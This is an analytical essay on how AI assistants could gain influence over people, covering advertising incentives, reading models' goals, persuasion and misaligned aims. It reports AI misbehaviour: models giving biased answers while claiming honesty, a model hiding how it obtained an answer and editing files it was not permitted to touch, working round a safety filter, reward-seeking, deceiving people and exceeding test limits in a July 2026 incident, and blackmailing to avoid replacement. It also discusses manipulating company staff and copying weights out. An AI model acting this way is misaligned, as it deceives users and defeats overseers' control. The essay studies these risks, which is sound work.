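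This is step 3 of the mechanism, and it removes a check on the AI's influence. A person who reads a chatbot's recommendation for a vacuum cleaner still has to buy it, and may notice a cheaper one while shopping. A person whose agent buys the vacuum cleaner may see only the receipt. They could ask the agent to list the alternatives and explain its choice, but people use agents to avoid that kind of work. An agent that writes someone's email also influences the recipients, who may never have agreed to use AI.

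AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced advertisements to ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026. Six months earlier, OpenAI had argued that its goals matched its users' because people who find ChatGPT helpful will want to subscribe long term. That argument is reasonable for subscribers, but advertisers pay to reach people whether or not the conversation helped them, so a company that depends on advertising has more reason to encourage visits for their own sake.

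None of this shows that sponsors affect ChatGPT's answers. Still, a company that has both advertisers and AI agents that make purchases for users will be under pressure to let the advertisers influence what the agents buy, and users would find it hard to tell if it did.

### How hard the influence is to withdraw

Critics of the argument say it leaves out how people resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. Societies fight over new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks people are unlikely to slide into dependence without a serious revolt.

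This is a good objection to any forecast that assumes the public will be passive. But the public can also act in AI's favour, as in the GPT-4o case, where the people who organised wanted to keep the model. Jedlička himself expects that employees, suppliers and others whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a bloc that defends it. Unlike the screenwriters, who had a clear interest in limiting AI, someone who relies on an assistant to do their accounts and remember their children's birthdays has a clear interest in keeping it.

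Competition can help when users notice that a product serves them badly, because they can leave it. In April 2025, complaints about absurd flattery led OpenAI to reverse an update within days. But competition gives companies little reason to fix a fault that users don't notice, and it puts them at a disadvantage if they remove one that users enjoy, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI that autumn. Anthropic found, as described earlier, that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their judgement, which suggests that faults users enjoy may not be rare.

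Users can also switch assistants easily, at least for now. In the retention example, even the more successful assistant lost 8% of its users every month. Switching becomes harder as an assistant builds up a memory of its user and gains access to their email, bank and calendar, but rival companies have a strong incentive to make it easy. The bigger limitation is that people who leave one assistant usually want another, whose developer also trains on users' ratings and tracks how many come back. Switching therefore reduces a single company's influence much more than the influence of AI assistants in general. A firm that gave up assistants altogether would have to compete against firms that still used them.

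Bad publicity is most likely to pressure a company to change when the harm is visible and traceable to a product. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The company added reminders to take breaks, alerts for parents and better detection of distress. A bias that nudged millions of people towards slightly worse investments would cause no deaths and probably no lawsuits, because no single investor could show what the assistant had cost them.

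Governments can do things that individual users can't, such as banning hidden sponsorship or making it easy to move one's data to a rival. Christiano expects such restrictions to work for a while, until the systems become too complicated for people to regulate without help from AI. He also expects countries that slow down sharply to fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička is more hopeful because the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently. The same dependence is therefore unlikely to develop everywhere at once, and a country that moves slowly may learn from the mistakes of one that doesn't.

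But Jedlička also stresses lock-in, in which early choices become hard to undo because of sunk costs, habits and the need to fit in with everyone else. Britain's railway companies built tracks of different widths until Parliament set a standard width in 1846. Governments have the most freedom before everyone has built on the same standard, which for AI agents probably means the next few years.

Perhaps the most important objection is that it is misleading to say AI systems gain influence when that influence belongs to the companies. This is correct for most of the evidence in this section. OpenAI decided what to reward, which version to release and when to remove it. The concern in such cases is corporate power, which has familiar remedies such as competition law.

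Companies don't control everything their products do to people. One Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT spoke to hundreds of millions of people by rewriting its instructions. Few institutions have ever had that kind of power over so many conversations. Yet the company was correcting flattery that it hadn't intended and had failed to recognise in its own tests two days earlier. It could act so quickly because the flattery was obvious enough for users to joke about it.

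## Whether an AI system's goals can be read

A slight preference for one kind of pension fund would be much harder to spot than GPT-4o's flattery, and someone would have to look for it. The evidence up to December 2026 supports premise 4, that nobody can yet reliably read the goals behind a system's preferences. Researchers can often tell that a model is representing an idea such as concealment while it works, and they can sometimes explain why it did a particular thing, but they have no method for showing that a model has no hidden goal.

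### What reading a goal would mean

A goal is something a system steers towards in many situations, changing its methods when circumstances change. Suppose an assistant recommends fund A to a saver, and an inspector wants to know why.

The inspector might detect a concept, for example by finding that the idea of a sales commission was active inside the network as it wrote. That wouldn't explain the decision, since the idea could have been active without affecting the choice of fund. To explain the decision, the inspector would have to show that the model would have recommended another fund if the idea had been absent. Certifying that the model has no objectionable aim at all is by far the hardest task, because it covers every conversation the model might have, including kinds nobody has thought to test.

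### What models leave out of their written reasoning

The easiest way to look for a model's goal is to read what it writes. Many current models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text faithfully recorded what shaped the answer, researchers would have less need to look inside the network.

In 2026, researchers tested whether several leading models changed their answers when an irrelevant detail in the question changed. In one test, the user asked for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet. The user would give money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number in one version of the question, or below it in the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards whichever side led to the donation, with Claude and Gemini models shifting most. Claude Opus 4.6 kept lowering one estimate until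 it fell below the 40 million needed for the donation, while insisting in its reasoning that the answer was honest. Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models were more likely to write openly that they were aiming for the donation.

Other tests checked whether models favoured the company that made them. When a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that the estimate was biased. GPT models didn't favour OpenAI here, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. When an engineer was considering a duller job at Anthropic, Claude cited more research that played down the value of interesting work.

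GPT-5.5 tended to choose what it preferred even when asked to choose at random. The researchers asked it to break a tie for a user by choosing randomly between two leisure activities, and its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the preferences it had stated separately. When it had access to a clock, which it could have used to make a random choice, the correlation was still 0.53, partly because it often looked at the time before deciding which activity that time would select. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14.

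A weakness of the giraffe test is that the user hints at which answer would be welcome, so the model may be trying to please. Claude models were still biased, but less so, when the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would pick the charity, which suggests that eagerness to please is part of the explanation. It explains less in the tests with activities and companies, where the user expressed no preference. Many of the biases were small, and the results don't provide a fair ranking of models because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models.

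This doesn't prove that the models were lying. A model may have no access to what shaped its answer, much as the analysts in the coin-flip trial repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. But whether or not the models were lying, an inspector who relied on their written reasoning would miss the bias.

### Looking for concepts inside the network

A language model represents ideas as patterns of activity spread across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns. To separate the patterns, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activity at each moment as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large stock. Researchers label each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly. If these were mostly about con artists, for example, they might call it "strategic manipulation".

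Anthropic used this method on Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in the model's system card (a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks) in April 2026. The company sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a worrying feature was unusually active. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and staff read the most concerning ones. Anthropic also trained an earlier version of the model to translate internal activity into English sentences. These translations can contain fabrications, so Anthropic trusts them mainly when the same concept appears repeatedly.

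In one case, Anthropic told an earlier version of Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which supports the view that this was an accident. Features associated with cheating became active after it saw the answer. The model submitted the answer without disclosing how it got it, and widened its margin of error to look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

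In that case, the model's own reasoning revealed what it was doing, but another case was more ambiguous. The model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, using code that deleted itself afterwards, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. That reason is plausible, but features for manipulation and concealment were active, and the translator described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

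Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding product, and found none in the final version of the model. The model wasn't trying to persuade anybody in these cases, and the "strategic manipulation" feature also became active when the model was only searching a computer for the grading criteria. The cases are evidence that a model can conceal things from its overseers and that traces of this may be visible inside the network, but not that Mythos Preview manipulates its users.

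Anthropic also ran a test closer to the commercial route, in which a fictional company told Mythos Preview to include sponsors' products in its cooking advice without telling the user. The model's replies gave no sign that it suspected a test, but the translator's descriptions of its internal activity included "Meta-evaluation context about advertising integrity". Anthropic found signs of such unstated suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion in an early version of the model, misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Most of the increase was in helping users with harmful requests, and the effect on deception was small. Good behaviour in a test of hidden advertising is therefore weaker evidence than it looks of how a model would treat real customers.

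### From an active concept to an explanation

A feature for something harmful can be active even when the model has no harmful goal, just as a pharmacist checking a dose may think about poisoning without wanting to poison anyone. When Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for login credentials, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Anthropic reran the episode with this feature strengthened, and the model was more likely to stop and refuse. With the feature weakened, the model didn't consider searching the memory and tried ordinary methods. The feature seems to represent both the idea of doing something risky and a sense that it is wrong, so an inspector who finds it active can't tell from that alone what the model will do.

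The tools can also give results that seem to conflict. A safety filter once blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but according to the translator's output, the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the model had a representation of getting round a check but didn't think this was wrong. That may well be correct, but it relies on a good deal of interpretation.

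Researchers can test whether an internal pattern causes a behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern and rerunning the model. Anthropic did this and found that patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. This partly explains why the model sometimes takes such actions. Anthropic had less success explaining how post-training had changed the model's behaviour. It couldn't trace the changes to particular internal patterns, and sometimes learned more by searching the training data for phrases related to the bad behaviour.

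### Audits of models with a planted aim

Nobody knows what goals an ordinary model has, if any, so nobody can check whether an inspection has found them. Researchers avoid this problem by giving a model a secret goal and asking other people to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and other researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies, and to hide this aim. They taught it about a list of invented flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the aim within three days. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

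This shows that inspection can work, and that access matters a lot. But the teams had good reason to think there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described the flaws. If an aim arose by accident, there might be no such documents. When auditors find nothing in an ordinary model, they can't tell whether it has no hidden aim or has one that their methods missed.

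### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

A model could plausibly develop the unintended aim of getting a good grade. During post-training, an automated grader scores the model's work, and the model may learn to do whatever it predicts will score well. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares the developer's intentions.

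Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader likes one thing and OpenAI's leaders like the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Any difference in how the copies behave shows whose wishes the model follows. The researchers first tried this on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

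They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor it would be honest but could complete the work only by lying. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
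| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted the grader would prefer. Deliberately training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat had a similar effect. It increased the average shift in that model's behaviour towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The released o3 had safety training, so these figures don't describe the product people used. They also come from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may seek reward in some settings but not others. But safety training may not be a complete answer, because a reward-seeking model trained not to lie in one kind of test may learn only that graders penalise lying there.

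The aim matters for influence because training partly rewards high ratings from people. An assistant that had learned to seek approval would tell users whatever it expected them to rate highly, and might stop when nobody was rating it. It could do this without revealing the aim in what it wrote. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding of internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

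### Certifying that no hidden aim exists

Anthropic has tried to argue publicly that its models have no dangerous hidden aims. A central claim of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". The evidence is Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to make models misaligned, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. Anthropic says that each of these alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they make a stronger case only if they don't share a weakness, and a model that recognised tests could undermine several of them at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. According to a security blogger's commentary,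 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

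METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. For influence through advice, the criticism matters more than the reassurance, because a model with limited abilities may be unable to cause a catastrophe but needs no special ability to favour one kind of fund in millions of conversations.

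Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but she points out that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on the tests.

### Amodei, Nanda and the race with capability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that interpretability was in a race with the growing intelligence of models. He hoped for something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He thought AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to be ignorant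 of how they work.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a less hopeful view the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Current tools leave some of a network's activity unexplained, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it. Nanda thinks tests of behaviour have serious weaknesses too, and recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In December 2025 his team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards methods that help with specific safety problems. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, responded to this shift in the field by defending the more ambitious aim of understanding networks fully.

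Amodei and Nanda agree that interpretability is useful, and disagree mostly about how reliable it can become in time. The work on Mythos Preview supports Amodei's case for investing in it, because the tools found signs of concealment in a leading model when the model's text was ambiguous. But Anthropic needed transcripts, training data and a lot of human judgement to interpret those signs, which is much closer to the role Nanda describes than to a brain scan. With 2027 only weeks away, METR's verdict suggests Nanda is right so far about guarantees.

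### Whether anyone needs to read the goal

Much of the harm from a bias in a model's answers doesn't depend on whether the model has a goal, and ordinary testing can often find the bias. The researchers who asked about giraffes and investments didn't have to look inside any model. A regulator could invent 10,000 savers, ask an assistant to advise each of them, and count how often it recommended the more expensive fund. If it did so far too often, the regulator could demand a correction without knowing whether the cause was a hidden payment, an accident of training or a goal of the model's own.

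But testers have to know what to look for. The tests of hidden bias worked because the researchers varied one chosen detail, and they would miss a bias that depends on a different one. The therapy chatbot described earlier, which learned to exploit a small, gullible minority, behaved properly with everyone else. Bias is also harder to identify when there is no correct answer to compare with, as in the analysts' choice between two defensible measures of farm productivity. A tester can show that the agent nearly always picks the same measure, but someone still has to decide whether that is a problem.

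A test also can't easily show what will happen to a lean once someone tries to correct it. Suppose the regulator orders the developer to stop its assistant recommending expensive funds. If the lean was a habit picked up from financial journalism, retraining will probably weaken it without producing a new one. If the assistant was recommending the funds to serve some further aim, it may pass the regulator's next test and start steering savers towards expensive insurance instead.

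## AI systems that persuade for their own ends

An assistant that switched from recommending expensive funds to recommending expensive insurance after being corrected would be a clear case of premise 5, that a system's biases could serve goals people wouldn't endorse, consistently enough for the effects to accumulate. By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI agents sometimes try to deceive real people to finish a task, but no comparable evidence of a model persuading people in pursuit of a lasting goal of its own.

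### From a goal to a reason to persuade

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, argue that a misaligned system would probably try to manipulate people. In its general form, the argument has four steps:

1. Training leaves a system with a lasting goal that its developers didn't intend.
2. Human help would advance that goal, almost whatever it is.
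3. Persuasion is a cheap way to get human help.
4. Many copies of the system talk to many people, and can all push in the same direction.

A model would have reason to win people over as allies only if its goal extended beyond a single conversation. A model that seeks only a high score for its current reply gains nothing from having an ally next month, so the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in versions of o3 wouldn't be enough by itself. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a longer-term goal could survive training if the training exercises never penalise it, or if the model learns to hide it so that developers don't remove it.

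Human help would be useful to an AI system pursuing most goals, because people control money, computers and whether the system is retrained. Dassanayake and colleagues focus on the staff of AI companies, who could give a system wider access or copy its weights to an outside computer. They note that cybersecurity researchers consistently identify people as the weakest link in a secure system. They also count bribery and blackmail as manipulation, although these work by changing a person's incentives.

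An AI system can write a persuasive message with almost no effort, but an employee who notices something odd can report it, and the developer can then retrain the system or shut it down. A system that took this risk into account might seldom try to persuade people for its own ends.

Copies of an AI system can push everyone in the same direction without coordinating, because they share the same weights and a goal stored there is present in every conversation. More ambitious plans have further requirements. To win an employee's trust over several months, a system has to remember earlier conversations or keep notes. If one copy is to persuade a minister while another persuades the minister's staff, the copies need some way to communicate. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* accepts that mass persuasion is harder without a shared memory, but suggests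 that copies could coordinate through shared documents.

### How much persuasive ability is enough

People use the word "superpersuasion" for very different abilities. *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive* describes a spectrum that runs from a charming system that builds trust gradually and exploits it later, to inputs that bypass conscious thought as an optical illusion does. Nobody knows whether inputs that persuade people this way exist.

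*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would need only a modest edge over people in persuasion if it chose its targets well. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained enormous power with human abilities, so an AI could help several ambitious people and then concentrate on whoever made progress. If society was too stable, it could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. The essay predicts that the heads of AI companies will be the first targets, because their models can reach nearly a billion people and write code that runs almost everywhere.

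AI systems arguably already have a modest edge in persuasion. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results of the trials against expert persuaders "definitive". But those trials measured opinions and small donations after a short conversation, and most of the effect on opinions faded within months. Helping someone seize a country would require keeping many people loyal for years, often against their own interests.

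The historical examples also prove only that people can gain this much power. Most people with such ambitions fail, as the essay concedes. Backing several candidates improves the odds that one will succeed, but any of them could expose the scheme. The winner would command an army and might decide the adviser was no longer needed.

Many stories of AI takeover assume that the system is a brilliant manipulator without explaining how it became one. Models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can score many attempts, and nobody can quickly score an attempt to start a political movement. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that evolution has been improving people's ability to persuade for a very long time, but not their ability to do mathematics, so AI may surpass people at persuasion much later than at mathematics. But a model in the levers study learned to pick out more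 persuasive replies, so at least some of the skill can be learned from data. It is unknown whether skill at shifting an opinion by ten points leads to skill at running a movement.

Another reader asks what an AI would do with power if it still needed people to keep the machinery running. One reply is that it would convince everyone it was safe and speed up the development of robots that could replace those workers. Although this plan doesn't require a dictator, many people would have to stay convinced until the robots were built.

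### An adviser inside government

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI wants to get rid of a longtime human adviser. The AI tells the politician that the adviser is disloyal. A think tank's report, many emails from constituents and a remark by the chief of staff all seem to support this, but they can all be traced to the same AI. The politician once ignored the AI's warnings about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

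The essay argues that an AI system could earn trust by giving good advice, then use that trust to get an occasional lie accepted without scrutiny. It doesn't claim that an AI could convince people of just anything, such as that 1 + 1 = 3, and suggests that this probably wouldn't be necessary. However, the argument concerns AI systems that outperform people at every remote job and make AI research a hundred times faster. To explore a pessimistic case, the essay also assumes that developers struggle to train these systems to do what they want and that different systems collude. It is therefore poor evidence that a slight edge would be enough.

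A critic commenting on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* points out that politicians have always had biased technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their field, and this hasn't destroyed democracies. The author replies that a human adviser can rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still do most of their own thinking. An AI that summarises their documents and conversations would also control much of the evidence they see. The critic agrees that politicians might be tempted to defer to such a system on every question of strategy, but wouldn't call this "persuasion".

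The critic is probably right about the word, and the experiments support the criticism. Analysts in the coin-flip trial adopted most of their agent's choices in about an hour, while eight weeks of hidden argument barely changed anyone's political views. If a misaligned system did gain influence over a government, it would probably do so more by being useful than by arguing well.

Sceptics reply that people are harder to fool than this suggests. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says that dozens or even hundreds of experiments show people changing their views in a sensible direction when they get a good argument based on facts or on an authority they trust. This is less reassuring about an AI assistant that has given a minister good advice for two years than about a stranger with a bad argument, because the minister has sensible reasons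 to trust the assistant.

Institutions offer more protection, because important decisions usually need several people to agree. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one official to approve something dangerous, and five officials have to sign. If they judge independently, the chance that all five sign is about 0.24%. But if they all rely on the same AI's summary of the case, their judgements are no longer independent, and the chance could be as high as 30%.

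*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* also argues that an AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while people may have to be constantly vigilant. If each attempt had a 0.24% chance of success, an AI that made 300 attempts would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. But if each attempt also had a 1% chance of leading someone to expose the AI, it would have a 95% chance of being exposed over those 300 attempts. Requiring several people to sign off is therefore most useful when they get their information from different places and somebody investigates suspicious failures.

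One of those places could be a rival AI. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't help much, since the rival may not want to expose the lie or may never see it. A politician who sees two systems disagree may also assume that one has made an ordinary mistake, and politicians who distrust their AI may lose ground to others who trust theirs. Experimental evidence is a little more encouraging. In Costello and colleagues' study of conspiracy theories, a second chatbot's rebuttal more than reversed the first one's effect. But the second chatbot knew exactly what the first had said, which a rival company's system normally wouldn't.

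### Cult leaders and chatbot delusions

Some people will give up their money, their families and occasionally their lives because of what a cult leader tells them. These cases are much weaker evidence of how easily typical people can be persuaded. If a cult leader recruits 100 followers in a city of a million, only 1 resident in 10,000 has joined, and we don't hear about the hundreds of would-be leaders who recruited nobody.

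*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that winning converts is hard, and that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and official adoption. But it argues that a god that actually answers prayers would win converts much more easily. One reader objects that the cult leader Charles Manson also used drugs and power games, which can't be reduced to finding the right words. Another points out that AI systems can already produce images, video and sound, and could recruit a charismatic person to speak for them.

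Cases of people developing delusions during long conversations with chatbots are more direct evidence, because the persuader is an existing AI. The essay takes these cases as proof that current systems can get people to ruin their own lives for nothing. It describes the people affected as probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that smarter models will affect a wider range of people. jsteinhardt (2026) says in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* that those affected already include people with no history of mental illness.

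Neither gives a rate, so they can't show how vulnerable a typical user is. If 10,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users developed delusions, many people would be harmed, but they would be only 1 in 70,000 users. Some of them would have become ill without a chatbot, and nobody has a control group to show how many.

Even if typical people aren't vulnerable, 10,000 devoted helpers could do a lot of damage. But the helpers would have to be in useful positions and share a goal, and they are unlikely to share one if sycophancy has only reinforced what each of them already believed. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* has the impression that the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful to an AI seldom become attached to one.

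The closest thing to a common cause was the campaign to bring back GPT-4o, which helped the model survive for a few more months. A contributor to *abramdemski's Shortform*, an online discussion, appears to be describing this episode when they say an AI's "brainwashed minions" got it restored after a shutdown. But some of the campaigners had ordinary practical complaints, and a popular product can attract defenders without having any aims of its own.

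### Whether models persuade unasked

In their audit, Poungpeth and colleagues found persuasive techniques in nearly every unprompted reply from a model, but in only 63% of human replies to the same posts. They didn't test whether the replies pushed users towards any particular conclusion.

Chang, Ho and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Emergent Persuasion* (2025). They removed the instruction to persuade from the APE test, in which a simulated user doubts a statement, and counted how often a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, argued for the statement anyway.

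The researchers first used steering vectors to make the model more evil, more sycophantic or more inclined to make things up while it wrote. The model took on these traits, but it didn't reliably become more likely to persuade. Even a vector built from examples of persuasion had no consistent effect.

Further training, which changes the model's weights, had much larger effects. The researchers trained one version on stereotypically harmful replies and another on about 1,000 arguments on harmless topics, after removing all the deliberately deceptive ones. The table shows how often each version argued for three kinds of statement.

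| Statements | Original model | After harmless persuasion | After harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Obviously harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The version trained on harmful replies also argued for only 6% of plain facts, compared with 91% for the original model.

The middle column matters more for ordinary products. A company might well train a model to sell shoes or encourage exercise, and that model could end up arguing for conspiracy theories even though the training data never mentioned them. The increase from 0% to 4% on the obviously harmful acts is only a handful of statements, but in one of them the model began to argue for kidnapping and torture.

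Chang and colleagues tested one small model with one set of persuasive arguments, and other models graded the replies. Their test also can't show that the model had acquired a goal, because every simulated user began by doubting the statement. A model that favoured conspiracy theories would get the same score as one that had learned to contradict every user. The second kind of model would push believers and doubters in opposite directions, so its effects on a whole population would largely cancel out.

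### The July 2026 incident

In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its tests in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), researchers ran a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond what the test allowed, including by trying to deceive people. In the most serious case, an agent needed a person's approval, and that person refused to give it. AISI found no resulting harm.

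Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted, across 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent.

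The agents were pursuing the task AISI had set. AISI hadn't told them to deceive anyone, but it also hadn't forbidden it, because it had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told. Some of the prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, since agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

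Experts disagree about how to interpret the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares it to the unexpected shortcuts that machine-learning systems have long found. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more alarmed, because agents from several developers keep taking unauthorised routes when these look useful. He says developers still can't stop this, despite a financial incentive worth billions of dollars.

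Both can be right. The incident is strong evidence that a capable agent may treat deceiving people as just another way to complete a task, which supports part of the argument from misaligned goals. It isn't evidence that the agent had any goal beyond the task, and it doesn't show much persuasive skill, since the person who mattered most refused. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought it unlikely that systems at the time could carry out advanced manipulation attacks. A year later, agents had shown that they would make a sustained attempt at manipulation, but there was still no evidence that they could succeed.

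The incident also makes coordination between copies seem more plausible. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left behind. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's agents had done something similar on a larger scale, sharing information through an internal system for weeks and resuming after the company shut this down. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, which concerns the same episode, describes those agents as cooperating and deceiving to pass an assigned task.

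### Telling an aim from an over-eager assistant

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports simulations in which models' behavior looks more like self-interest. Models had a harmless job, such as managing a company's email, and then learned something that gave them a reason to misbehave. In one simulation, five leading models of the time resorted to blackmail in 79% to 96% of runs. A threat to the model, such as a plan to replace it, was enough to trigger blackmail.

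Even here the motive is ambiguous, because a model might resist being replaced either to protect itself or to finish its work. Researchers can separate the two motives by telling the model that its successor will carry on with exactly the same work, so that finishing the work is no longer a reason to resist. A model that still resisted might be protecting itself, or it might be acting out the stories about threatened machines that are common in its training data. Anthropic was also searching for scenarios that would bring out harmful behaviour, so the high rates don't show how often a model would face such a situation.

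Another way to tell an over-eager agent from one with its own aim is to change the task. An over-eager agent's deceptions should change with its instructions. It may deceive the people guarding a protected file when told to find the file, and hotel managers when told to organise a conference. An agent with its own aim should keep pursuing that aim whatever its task, perhaps by exaggerating its reliability or asking for more access than the work requires.

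The most informative test would give the agent a task that conflicts with its suspected aim. An over-eager agent pursues its task too hard, so it shouldn't deliberately do the task badly. If an agent repeatedly sacrificed success on different tasks in ways that served the same aim, over-eagerness would be a poor explanation. A model that recognised the test could still behave well until it was over, so researchers would also want to check records of ordinary use.

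These tests get harder to apply as people give agents broader tasks. Suppose a company tells its agent to increase sales, with no end date. The agent then has a lasting goal and a reason to win people over. Investigators would find its copies pushing customers the same way in thousands of conversations, but this would only show that the agent was doing its job. To conclude that it had an aim of its own, they would need to find cases where it had persuaded people to do something that reduced the company's sales.

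## Which safety problem comes first

If an AI system were pursuing an aim of its own, hidden by good sales figures, the people investigating it would probably be using AI systems to help them. Premise 6, which generalises this worry, is that AI influence becomes a problem before the other dangers of AI do and may make them harder to solve. Whether that is true depends partly on what "before" means.

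### Three kinds of order

Suppose a couple buys an old house and notices a damp patch on the bedroom ceiling. Weeks later an electrician finds dangerous wiring, but she can't replace it until someone clears asbestos from the loft. The damp appeared first and the asbestos has to be fixed first, but the couple should probably spend the next hour buying smoke alarms, because the wiring could start a fire tonight and the asbestos contractor can't come until March.

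The safety problem that "comes first" could be the one that appears first, the one people must solve before they can solve the others, or the one that most deserves work now. Persuasive chatbots might appear before dangerous hacking agents, and researchers might have to learn to read models' goals before they can deal with either. An engineer might still do the most good today by protecting a hospital's computers.

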